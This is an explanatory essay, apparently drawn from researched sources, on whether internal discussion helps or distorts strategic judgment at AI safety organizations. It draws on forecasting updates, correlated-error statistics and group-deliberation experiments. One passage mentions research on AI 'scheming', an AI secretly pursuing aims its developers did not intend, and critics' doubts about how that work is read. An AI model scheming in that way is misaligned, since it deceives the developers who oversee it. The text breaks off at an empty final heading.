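# Does internal deliberation improve or distort strategic judgment at AI safety organizations?

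## What these organizations must judge, and how to tell whether discussion helped

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, evaluators, funders and company teams that work to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Most are small and settle large questions much as other small organizations do, with colleagues exchanging reasons before they decide. Psychologists have studied this kind of deliberation for decades, mostly in mock juries and laboratory groups, with mixed results. Discussion can let one person's knowledge correct everyone else's mistake, but it can also make a group more confident in a mistake its members already shared. It is hard to establish which happens more often at AI safety organizations, because they can rarely check their conclusions against a known answer.

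### The organizations and their questions

Research nonprofits such as Redwood Research work outside the companies that build AI models and study how to make those models safe. Evaluators such as METR, also a nonprofit, test the companies' models for dangerous abilities. Funders decide which of these groups can pay their staff. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups concerned with very powerful AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have small safety teams of their own. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

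People move easily between the four kinds. METR began as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI. METR's own founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving. The same group of donors pays for much of new researchers' training.

These organizations must decide whether to work with AI companies at all. Cooperation can give them access to unreleased models and some influence over how companies handle them, but it may reduce their independence. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies (Bengio 2026, *Bengio*). He wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing work he loved. A few weeks earlier, Benton (2026) had explained his move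 to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, arguing that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Other people with similar fears still work inside those companies.

These organizations must also judge which research to fund. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations happen inside a model) "misguided". He blamed the surge on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in the area, while many trainees still want to enter it.

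These organizations must also judge how soon to expect dangerous systems. The answer shapes the other two judgments, since a group that expects such systems next year will not fund a ten-year research program. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, all said they now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones.

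### Why outcomes seldom settle the matter

A weather forecaster learns within a day whether the forecast was right, but a funder who backs interpretability may wait a decade to find out, and even then will not see what the money would have done elsewhere. An evaluator that cooperates with a company and sees no disaster cannot tell whether cooperation prevented one or whether none was coming. If a judgment turns out badly enough, there may be nobody left who can learn from it.

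Forecasts of AI progress seem to be an exception because they can be checked when their dates arrive, but the result can depend on which quantity is checked. The AI Futures Project is one of the few organizations to have graded itself. Its scenario *AI 2027*, which describes how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027, included numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on those measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By that test the scenario was too fast. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. If so, Lifland and colleagues calculated, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These results concern different quantities and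 don't contradict each other, but anyone using them to judge whether the group's picture of the future was sound would have received opposite answers within a year.

The group's own confidence was also little help in judging how long a forecast would last. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved and that, with better evidence, they felt "somewhat more confident". The sharp revision came three months later, but METR's estimate was new information, so the reversal does not prove that the August reasoning was poor.

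Outside reviewers could correct some of the errors that outcomes do not reveal. Much of the field has chosen to do without them, because peer review is slow and many researchers think they have little time. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

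That leaves colleagues, whose agreement makes the question feel closed. Levine and Smith (2013) give one reason in *Group Cognition*. Someone who wants to hold a view, and also wants it to be true, may try to persuade others partly to prove it to themselves. This works only if they believe the others were convinced and did not merely go along. Agreement obtained this way reassures them but is poor evidence that the view is true. Transformer similarly worries that when the field's funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings, groupthink may be mistaken for truth.

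### Three yardsticks

To say that discussion "helped" is to compare the group's answer with something. Researchers mostly use three comparisons, and they can disagree.

Suppose three colleagues each forecast how many months an AI system will take to pass some test, and the true figure turns out to be 20. Before anyone speaks, Ana writes down 14, Ben 22 and Chloe 36. In the discussion, Chloe argues well, Ana moves toward Chloe's estimate, and they settle on 26.

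| | Answer | Error in months |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | (14, 22 and 36) | 8 (the mean of 6, 2 and 16) |
| Best member (Ben) | 22 | 2 |
| Statistical group (mean of the separate answers) | 24 | 4 |
| Group after discussion | 26 | 6 |

The group did better after discussion than its average member had done alone, missing by 6 months instead of 8. But it did worse than the statistical group, which is the average or median of judgments that people make separately. Averaging the three members' separate estimates would have given a closer answer, and taking their median, 22, would have given a closer one still. If the outcome had never become known, an observer would have seen only that three people whose estimates had been 22 months apart now agreed.

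Beating the average member is a low bar. For any set of answers, the error of their mean is never larger than the mean of their errors:

|mean(x) − t| ≤ mean|x − t|

where x stands for the members' answers and t for the truth. Misses on opposite sides cancel; misses on the same side do not, and then the two quantities are equal. If Ana had written 26 instead of 14, she would still have missed by 6, but the average of the slips would have risen to 28 and missed by 8, no better than the average member. So a group can always match or beat its average member without a word of discussion, but how much it gains depends on whether its members err in different directions.

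Sunstein's 2005 law review article *Group Judgments* uses the statistical group as its benchmark for this reason. When 787 visitors to an English fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. A committee that met and reached 1,197 would have deserved no credit for the meeting. But a statistical group's answer can also be far from the truth. When Sunstein asked law professors at the University of Chicago for the weight of the fuel that powers a space shuttle, their median answer was 200,000 pounds, and the right answer is four million.

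The best member is the hardest of the yardsticks to beat and the least practical, since nobody knows who the best member is until the answer is in. On questions with definite answers, Sunstein's review of the experiments found that discussing groups do about as well as their average member or slightly better, and worse than their best. Discussion reliably does two other things. It narrows the spread of opinion, and it raises members' confidence whether or not they are right. (He also lists the ways in which discussion goes wrong, among them cascades and polarization.)

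*The Task Space* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with similar but more detailed results. In it, 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, either alone or in groups of three or six. The researchers compared each group with a matched set of people who had worked alone. Groups beat a randomly chosen member of the matched set in 93% of conditions, but beat its best member in only 26%. Compared with that best member, groups ranged from three times worse to 60% better. Neither comparison includes the statistical group, so we can't conclude from the 93% that talking was better than averaging.

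### Answers that someone can show, and answers that nobody can

The strongest predictor of group advantage in that experiment was whether a task had a demonstrably correct answer. Uncertainty about whether a solution was right pulled the other way. The idea goes back to the psychologist Patrick Laughlin, who placed tasks on a line from "intellective", such as an algebra problem, to "judgmental", such as a jury's verdict. In Levine and Smith's account of his work with Alan Ellis, an answer is demonstrable when four conditions hold:

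1. The group agrees on a system, verbal or mathematical, for reaching the answer.
2. The members have enough information to reach it by that system.
3. At least one member knows the answer and is willing and able to demonstrate it.
4. The others can recognize the answer when they see it.

When a correct answer is obvious once stated, a group needs only one member who knows it to get it right, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, the right answer usually needs a second supporter. On questions of judgment, the larger faction tends to prevail whether or not it is right, because it has more arguments and speaking time, and because people in a small minority grow unsure of themselves.

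Most AI strategy falls toward the judgmental end. When an evaluator decides whether to cooperate with a company, there is no agreed method for weighing access against independence, so the first condition fails. Information is missing too, including what the company will do under pressure in two years. Someone in the room may well have the right answer, but they can't prove it, and their colleagues couldn't tell it from a well-argued wrong one.

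The distinction is a matter of degree, however, and a large judgment often contains smaller questions that people can check. Laughlin's card experiments are a useful model. Groups had to guess a hidden rule, such as "diamonds", from a growing row of cards. Members could demonstrate whether a proposed rule fitted the cards so far, but not which of several surviving rules to test next, and on that question groups often went with the majority. Even so, a member who proposed the correct rule usually won in the end, because new cards kept eliminating the others. A safety organization can likewise check whether an experiment replicates or whether a forecast about a benchmark came true, but it mostly lacks a steady supply of new evidence.

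Sunstein analyzes only questions with correct answers, then infers that if discussion often fails on those, it probably fails on harder ones too. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Discussing an open question may also help in ways that no score measures, such as by raising an option nobody had considered.

### Own view and adjusted view

Every measure above depends on knowing what members thought before they influenced one another. Many people in the field draw a useful distinction between independent impressions and all-things-considered views. EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as a belief that a person forms without deferring to the beliefs of others. An all-things-considered view is what the person believes after allowing for such deference. According to the entry, Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights"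 and "credence all things considered". A person can listen to a colleague's argument and still have an independent impression, but not if they move toward the colleague's conclusion simply because a sensible person holds it.

Both are useful, for different purposes. Ana, who wrote 14 months, might revise her estimate to 20 after learning that Ben and Chloe expect longer, and 20 may be the better number for her to plan by. But if she submits 20, Ben's and Chloe's opinions count twice in the average, and the slips no longer record three separate judgments. An organization that wants to score its discussions therefore needs people to write down their independent impressions before the meeting.

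### What the direct evidence can bear

Evidence from inside AI safety organizations consists of documents, a few staff surveys (including one at Anthropic), public departures, published forecasts and journalism. None of it was collected to find out whether discussion helps, and each kind has its own bias.

Companies review their documents before outsiders read them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications in papers, and that the prospect of review affected which projects people took on. Transformer based its account on interviews and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

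Departures are better evidence that a disagreement existed than of who was right. They are also a selected sample, since people who stay seldom publish their reasons. The timing of public explanations can also depend on other people. Benton had planned to write about his move later, but did so in September because a colleague had resigned that week.

Published forecasts are the most useful of these records because they have dates and numbers, but they show people's conclusions and not how they reached them. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The published figures don't show whether the two reached similar conclusions separately from the same evidence or one followed the other.

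No published controlled study appears to have recorded the separate answers of an AI safety organization's members, randomly assigned which groups would talk, and scored the results against what happened. Laboratory findings therefore apply to these organizations only by analogy, and the differences could make discussion either more or less helpful than it was in the laboratory. Hu's participants came from a research panel and worked on short tasks. Colleagues at a safety nonprofit know who is expert in what, and Levine and Smith report that groups with this knowledge make better use of facts held by a single member. Colleagues also depend on one another for jobs, references and grants, unlike participants in an online experiment.

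## How much agreement among similar colleagues proves

When outcomes can't settle a question, people tend to rely on their colleagues' agreement instead. If twelve people at an AI safety organization separately reach the same conclusion, their agreement is strong support when they would have made different mistakes, and weak support when one misleading report or shared assumption could have led them all to the same error. Statisticians can quantify this difference.

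### The effective number of judges

Suppose n equally accurate colleagues each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. Over many questions the errors average zero, and their variance (the average squared error) is σ². Each person's error has two parts. One comes from something everyone shares, such as a report they all read, and is the same for all n people. The other is personal and unrelated to anyone else's. The error correlation, ρ, is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part.

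The shared part then has variance ρσ², and the personal part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging does nothing to the shared part, because the average of n copies of a number is that number. The personal parts partly cancel, which divides their variance by n. So the error of the group's average has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For m fully independent judges, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent judges who would do as well as the n correlated ones:

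m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation ρ | 6 staff | 12 staff | 24 staff | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 24 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, twelve staff are equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges, and at 0.5 to about 1.8. As the group grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, but never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

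An organization with ρ = 0.5 that doubles its staff from 12 to 24 by hiring more people like those it has gains less than a tenth of an effective judge. If it consults one equally able outsider whose errors are unrelated to the staff's, it gains one full effective judge, for a total of about 2.8. That requires giving the outsider's judgment about a third of the total weight. If the outsider counts as only one vote in thirteen, the total is about 2.1.

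Nobody seems to have measured the correlation (ρ) between colleagues' errors inside an AI safety organization. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier research finding that errors among human forecasters in a crowd typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation is probably higher among colleagues who share training and funders, though that is a guess, and it must vary by question. The same twelve people might make unrelated mistakes about how long a project will take but the same mistake about whether AI companies keep their promises.

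### What convergence hides

The narrowing of opinion that discussion brings can improve the members without improving the group. An identity sometimes called the diversity prediction theorem shows why. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, write it in symbols; in words it is

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − spread of their estimates

where the spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Suppose the truth is 10 and three colleagues estimate 4, 8 and 12. They talk, and all settle on 8.

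| | Estimates | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 4, 8, 12 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 4 |
| After discussion | 8, 8, 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

On average, the members are much closer to the truth than before, and they would have reason to think the meeting went well. All of the gain went to the person who had said 4, since the other two were off by 2 before and still are. But the group's answer was already 8 before anyone spoke, so the discussion removed the spread in estimates without making the group's answer more accurate.

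Experiments on estimation show members improving in this way. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions, saw one another's answers and estimated again. Their median error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, which helps a person who must act alone. But *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how, when most of the group errs in the same direction, estimates then cluster more tightly around the wrong value, so the group seems to agree on an answer that may be far from the truth.

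Adding people who disagree doesn't necessarily make a group's average more accurate. The identity subtracts the spread of estimates from the members' average error, but that average error can grow along with the spread. If the colleague who said 12 had said 30, the spread would have been much larger and the group's average would have been 14, twice as far from the truth as before. Reia and Fontanari checked this against half a century of forecasts of US economic output by professional economists, about 37 of them in a typical round. When the economists disagreed more, their average tended to be further from the truth, probably because hard questions produce both disagreement and error. Sharp disagreement about AI timelines within an organization may likewise only mean that the question is hard.

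### Counting one report six times

Shared evidence causes a related mistake when people combine opinions about whether something is true. Suppose a funder thinks a line of safety research has a 30% chance of working, or odds of 3 to 7. Then a report appears that is three times as likely to exist if the research works as if it doesn't. The odds become 9 to 7, a probability of about 56%.

Now suppose the funder has not read the report but hears from six colleagues who each read it and found it convincing. If the funder treats them as six independent signals and triples the odds for each, the odds become 2,187 to 7, and the funder is more than 99% sure. All of the excess confidence comes from counting one report six times. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, analyzed the general problem of experts whose opinions depend on shared information.

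Six readers still provide somewhat more evidence than one, because a single reader is more likely to misunderstand the report or miss a flaw in it. But they can only confirm what the report contains. If a perfect reading would multiply the odds by four, and one fallible reader's judgment multiplies them by three, then adding readers can't raise the factor above four. The funder should end up at 63% at most.

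### Where shared errors come from

AI safety organizations have several sources of shared error, and the field's small size strengthens most of them. One is hiring through personal connections. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told the publication Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take on someone he already knew. Another is common funders, because people who want grants learn which projects the funders find promising. Researchers also read the same things. Many publish first on LessWrong, an online forum, and on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, which admits people only after existing members have come to trust them.

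Shared motives can also push everyone's errors in the same direction. Transformer quotes researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They point out that most people who do these studies are sincerely concerned about powerful AI, and may therefore read too much into behavior that looks rogue. They compare the field to research on ape language fifty years ago.

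AI models are a newer source of shared error. Staff who put a strategic question to the same assistant take on whatever errors it makes, and consulting several different models may help less than they expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so by the formula above the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation.

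Forecasting shows the same pattern. Spiro gave 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors correlated at 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) similarly estimates that ten copies of a single model trading in a simulated market are worth about 1.4. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone.

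*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models which both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will often agree, even if neither has influenced the other and they have no common source. Kohli allowed for difficulty, which explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Spiro's correlation of 0.77 is harder to interpret, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecaster miss in the same direction. Even people who had never heard of one another would then show some correlation.

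It is also unclear how often people who consult the models adopt their errors. Spiro compared Metaculus forecasts on 179 questions before and after the release of ChatGPT and, after adjusting for everyone's movement toward the truth, found no sign that people had moved toward the models' errors. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters at the time were much more accurate than the models. Someone at a small nonprofit who asks an assistant about a subject outside their expertise may defer to it more.

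### The argument over value alignment

Most AI safety nonprofits depend on donors who worry about powerful AI. These donors very often have strong ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Some members have argued for years that the movement puts too much weight on "value alignment", meaning agreement with its basic aims and ways of thinking.

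They argue that nobody knows the best way to protect the long-term future, so the movement will certainly make mistakes and can succeed only if somebody notices them. In their account, organizations still prefer to hire people who already agree, because such people work together smoothly. Leaders choose who gets grants and jobs, and they move between the organizations that make these choices. The movement also prizes intelligence, so a newcomer who doubts a leader's basic assumption risks looking slow. Small disagreements remain welcome and make the group feel open to criticism, but objections to its central assumptions become rare because nobody present finds the alternative plausible enough to investigate. Some critics go further and say that funders and employers pass over outside experts in favor of inexperienced people who share the movement's outlook.

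The critics rely largely on their own experience and on surveys showing that members have similar backgrounds and ethical views. Neither shows how often members make the same mistakes, which the formula depends on. Two people who both want to prevent an AI catastrophe can make unrelated errors about how fast computer chips will improve, while people with nothing else in common will make the same error if they copy a wrong figure from the same table.

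One reply is that shared aims save time. The critics accept that a team would get little done if it had to reargue its purpose every month. Speed matters especially to people who expect dangerous systems within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

Another reply is that colleagues may agree because they are well informed. Shared training that makes everyone a better judge may be worth some loss of independence, and the formula shows how much. Suppose the errors of one group of twelve colleagues correlate at 0.5 and those of another twelve correlate at 0.1. The two groups' averages are equally accurate when members of the less correlated group typically miss by about 75% more. Shared training that raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore has to improve individual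 judgment a great deal to make the group's average more accurate. If it raises the correlation only to 0.2, members of the less correlated group can miss by only about 23% more before their average becomes the less accurate one.

Colleagues can't tell from close agreement whether they are all good judges or all share the same error. The expected variance among their estimates is σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of each person's error and ρ is the correlation between their errors, so it is small if either σ² is low or ρ is high. To tell the two cases apart, they need to compare their estimates with outcomes, or with the judgments of able people with different training and sources who have looked at the same question.

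### Six forecasters and one report

The AI Futures Project's change of mind in November 2026 is a good test of these ideas because the group published its reasons. In August, Lifland and colleagues had given widely differing median dates for the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Eli Lifland's January 2030. By November, these three and their three co-authors all expected the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

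They said the biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They calculated that METR's findings implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

The six names add some checking of the step from METR's number to a date. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028. But the methods overlap. One takes the group's existing model and keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, so it can't check that estimate. Another extends Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI now does. Two use workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, which Lifland and colleagues warn may be too optimistic.

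In August of that year, three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive had already given similar dates, and the authors took this as a "somewhat encouraging sign" that their forecasts were robust. But all three methods set the same input to the same model, so an error elsewhere in the model would affect all three estimates. Kokotajlo also set one of his own numbers partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher. For the April shift in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates, the AI Futures Project had also relied heavily on METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete.

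The six authors could not check METR's underlying evidence. Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. If METR misread that material, all six authors are wrong for the same reason.

It was still reasonable for each of them to update, because one good report can be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecasters had given a 10% chance to AI progress being faster than their model allowed, and that in such a world a speed-up of this size by November had a 40% chance. Their model gave that speed-up a 4% chance at most. Seeing it would then raise the 10% to at least 53%. If there was also a one-in-five chance that METR would report such a speed-up when none had occurred, the 10% would rise only to about 20%. So most of the disagreement a reader could have with the group is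 about how far to trust METR, and on that question six people who have seen the same public report provide little more evidence than one. The forecasters wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would change the main conclusions.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the same report and gave a lower estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them should have updated months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. On that view, the forecasters had most of the evidence before November, and METR's report mainly persuaded them to believe it.

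## When argument makes a group more accurate

Argument can sometimes remove an error that every colleague shares, which averaging cannot do. If eleven people at an AI safety organization have misread the scale of a graph and the twelfth points at the axis, the other eleven can correct themselves within a minute, even if nobody knew beforehand which of the twelve was reliable.

### Why people reason better against each other

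The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explained this pattern in their 2011 article *Why do humans reason?* Their "argumentative theory" holds that reasoning developed mainly to persuade other people and to judge their attempts at persuasion. Speakers look for reasons that support their own side and often stop at the first passable one, because they can look for a better one if a listener objects. Listeners check arguments more strictly, because accepting a bad one could harm them. A person thinking alone looks for supporting reasons but mostly doesn't check them as a listener would.

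If this is right, discussion should improve judgment when members disagree at the start and want the right answer. When everyone already favors the same conclusion, nobody checks the arguments the way a listener who disagreed would. The claim about how reasoning developed is hard to test, but a safety organization can set it aside and ask only whether good arguments persuade people to give up a popular wrong answer.

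Psychologists have long studied when argument makes a group more accurate with a puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people choose the A and the 4, but the right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

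In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) analyzed 100 groups of about four people who discussed a card-selection puzzle by text chat. About 11% of members had chosen the right cards before the discussion. Discussion raised the share of correct members in 41 groups, lowered it in 4 and made no difference in 55. With partial credit, 77 groups improved.

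If 11% of people can solve the puzzle alone, about 37 of every 100 four-person groups should include at least one solver. The 41 improved groups are therefore roughly what we would expect if solvers usually convinced at least one colleague, though the totals don't show that solvers did the convincing. Only 11 groups fully agreed on the right cards, and 13 fully agreed on wrong ones. This is a weak result for a problem with a two-line proof. However, about a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and colleagues who must live with a decision would probably listen to the whole proof.

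### Several small discussions

Few strategic questions have answers that can be proved, so experiments on estimates are a closer guide. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Each person had 20 seconds to write down an answer to each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Afterwards everyone answered all eight again alone.

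The researchers had complete records for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 people's first answers. Answering a second time doesn't explain the gain, because it reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on the questions that nobody discussed. The researchers also tried seven simple ways of combining the members' first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident person, and the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than all seven. They then repeated the procedure with 100 students and asked how each group had reached agreement. The students gave the highest rating to sharing arguments and reasoning together.

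One group's agreed answer was not measurably better than the average of its five members' first answers, and the average of two groups' agreed answers was no better than the average of their ten members' first answers. Agreed answers had an advantage only when three or more groups were averaged. Discussion made the answers a little less biased, but it also drew the answers within each group together and pushed the groups further apart, so any single group might be far from the correct answer. Averaging several groups evens out those differences and keeps the lower bias.

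An AI safety organization that settles a question in one meeting gets only one group answer, so it should not expect much of this gain. Twelve staff could instead split into three groups of four, deliberate separately, and average their three answers. This extrapolates from an auditorium of strangers, and it would not correct for a misleading report that all twelve had read. The questions were also about facts that somebody in a random group of five might half remember, whereas nobody can remember a future event such as the year in which AI will automate research.

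### When the people nearer the truth hold their ground

An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, each student in a separate cubicle. The students answered questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for getting close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, all twelve answers for others, and nothing for the rest.

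When the students saw others' answers, their estimates drew together and they became more confident, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The estimates shifted so that the true answer lay nearer the edge of their range, and anyone who trusted the middle of the range would have been worse off.

These students could not talk, so nobody could explain why an answer was right. That can't account for the whole difference, because Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported in 2017 that people who saw only one another's numbers did improve. In his 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker reported that the group's average became more accurate when everyone was connected to the same number of others. When a few people had far more influence than the rest, accuracy depended on whether those few were right.

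*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) explains both results by looking at whose first estimate carries the most weight in the final average. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe's forecasts averaged 24 months when the truth was 20. Suppose each of them hears the average and either moves halfway toward it or keeps their original forecast.

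| Who moves | Estimates afterwards | Group's average | Group's error | Average member's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14, 22, 36 | 24 | 4 | 8 |
| Everyone | 19, 23, 30 | 24 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Only Chloe | 14, 22, 30 | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| Everyone but Chloe | 19, 23, 36 | 26 | 6 | 6.7 |

Chloe's first estimate is the furthest from the truth. If only she revises her estimate, her first one makes up 22% of the final average, and that average is more accurate than the group's first one. If everyone except her revises, it makes up 44%, and the final average is less accurate. In both cases the average member ends up closer to the truth, as the average student in Zurich must have done.

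Pilgrim and Becker give the general rule as

change in the group's average ÷ spread of first estimates = c × r

where the spread is the standard deviation, c measures how unequal the members' influence is, and r is the correlation between a member's influence and their error, counted as positive for overestimates and negative for underestimates. If everyone has the same influence, c is zero and the average can't move. If the people who overestimate have the most influence, the average rises.

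Social influence helps a group when the people nearer the truth revise least. This often happens in estimation experiments, since more accurate people tend to give less weight to what others say. Herding, Pilgrim and Becker's term for following whoever is closest to the average, can cancel the influence of the accurate members. A group can also lose the benefit by following its most accurate members too far and overshooting the truth, because even the best member may be further from the truth than the group's initial average.

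*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* adds that the effect of social influence depends on the pattern of first guesses. In Lorenz's experiment, the students' median guess at Switzerland's population density was 130 people per square kilometer, while the true figure was 184. A few enormous guesses pushed the mean to 2,644. In a group like that, almost anyone who dominates the conversation will pull the mean toward the truth, whether or not they know the subject.

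At a safety organization, nobody can tell who is closer to the truth about AI timelines. A colleague who won't budge may have better evidence or may just be stubborn. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to improve their combined estimate. Navajas and colleagues included a similar rule among the seven they tested, giving more weight to people who had changed their minds least, but groups that talked did better than this rule.

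### Jurors who speak only when they disagree

Models of estimates leave out the facts behind them and whether anyone mentions those facts. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) includes both in a model of deliberating jurors. Suppose 100 facts bear on a choice between two options, 60 favoring the better option and 40 the worse. Each juror starts with a random sample of the facts and supports whichever option more of those facts favor. The group votes. Jurors who disagree with the result then share every fact they hold for their own side, to correct what they see as the group's mistake, while jurors who agree see nothing to correct and stay silent. Everyone takes in the new facts and the group votes again. This repeats until nobody has anything to add.

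Suppose each juror in a large group starts with 21 facts. The first vote will almost certainly favor the better option. But the dissenters between them hold all 40 facts for the worse option, and they share them. Every juror now knows 40 facts for the worse option and at most 21 for the better one, so the majority switches. The group is now unanimous and wrong, and further discussion would not help because nobody is left to present the facts for the better option.

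Bauer and Haret prove that, apart from a narrow band of values, a large group ends on the better option if each juror starts with more facts than exist in total for the worse one, here more than 40, and on the worse option otherwise. Just above 40, the first round still favors the worse option, but a very few jurors happened to draw almost nothing but facts for the better one. They dissent in the next round and bring the group back. An organization of twelve is unlikely to include such a person. Its members would need roughly 69 of the 100 facts each before most of them could hear the dissenters' whole case for the worse option and still prefer the better one.

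Bauer and Haret think the unhappy range may be more realistic. In their simulations, groups below the threshold did much better when facts supporting the better option were somewhat harder to find, because its supporters then started in the minority and were the ones who spoke up.

The model leaves out much of what makes argument useful. Its jurors count facts but never question whether a fact is true or relevant, which is the listener's job in Mercier and Sperber's theory. Still, the way the group fails is familiar. For example, a team that broadly favors cooperating with an AI company might ask its one skeptic to explain, hear six good objections, and never list its own reasons because everybody seems to share them. In the model, a large group would always choose correctly if the jurors who agreed with the majority also shared their facts.

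### Panels of AI models

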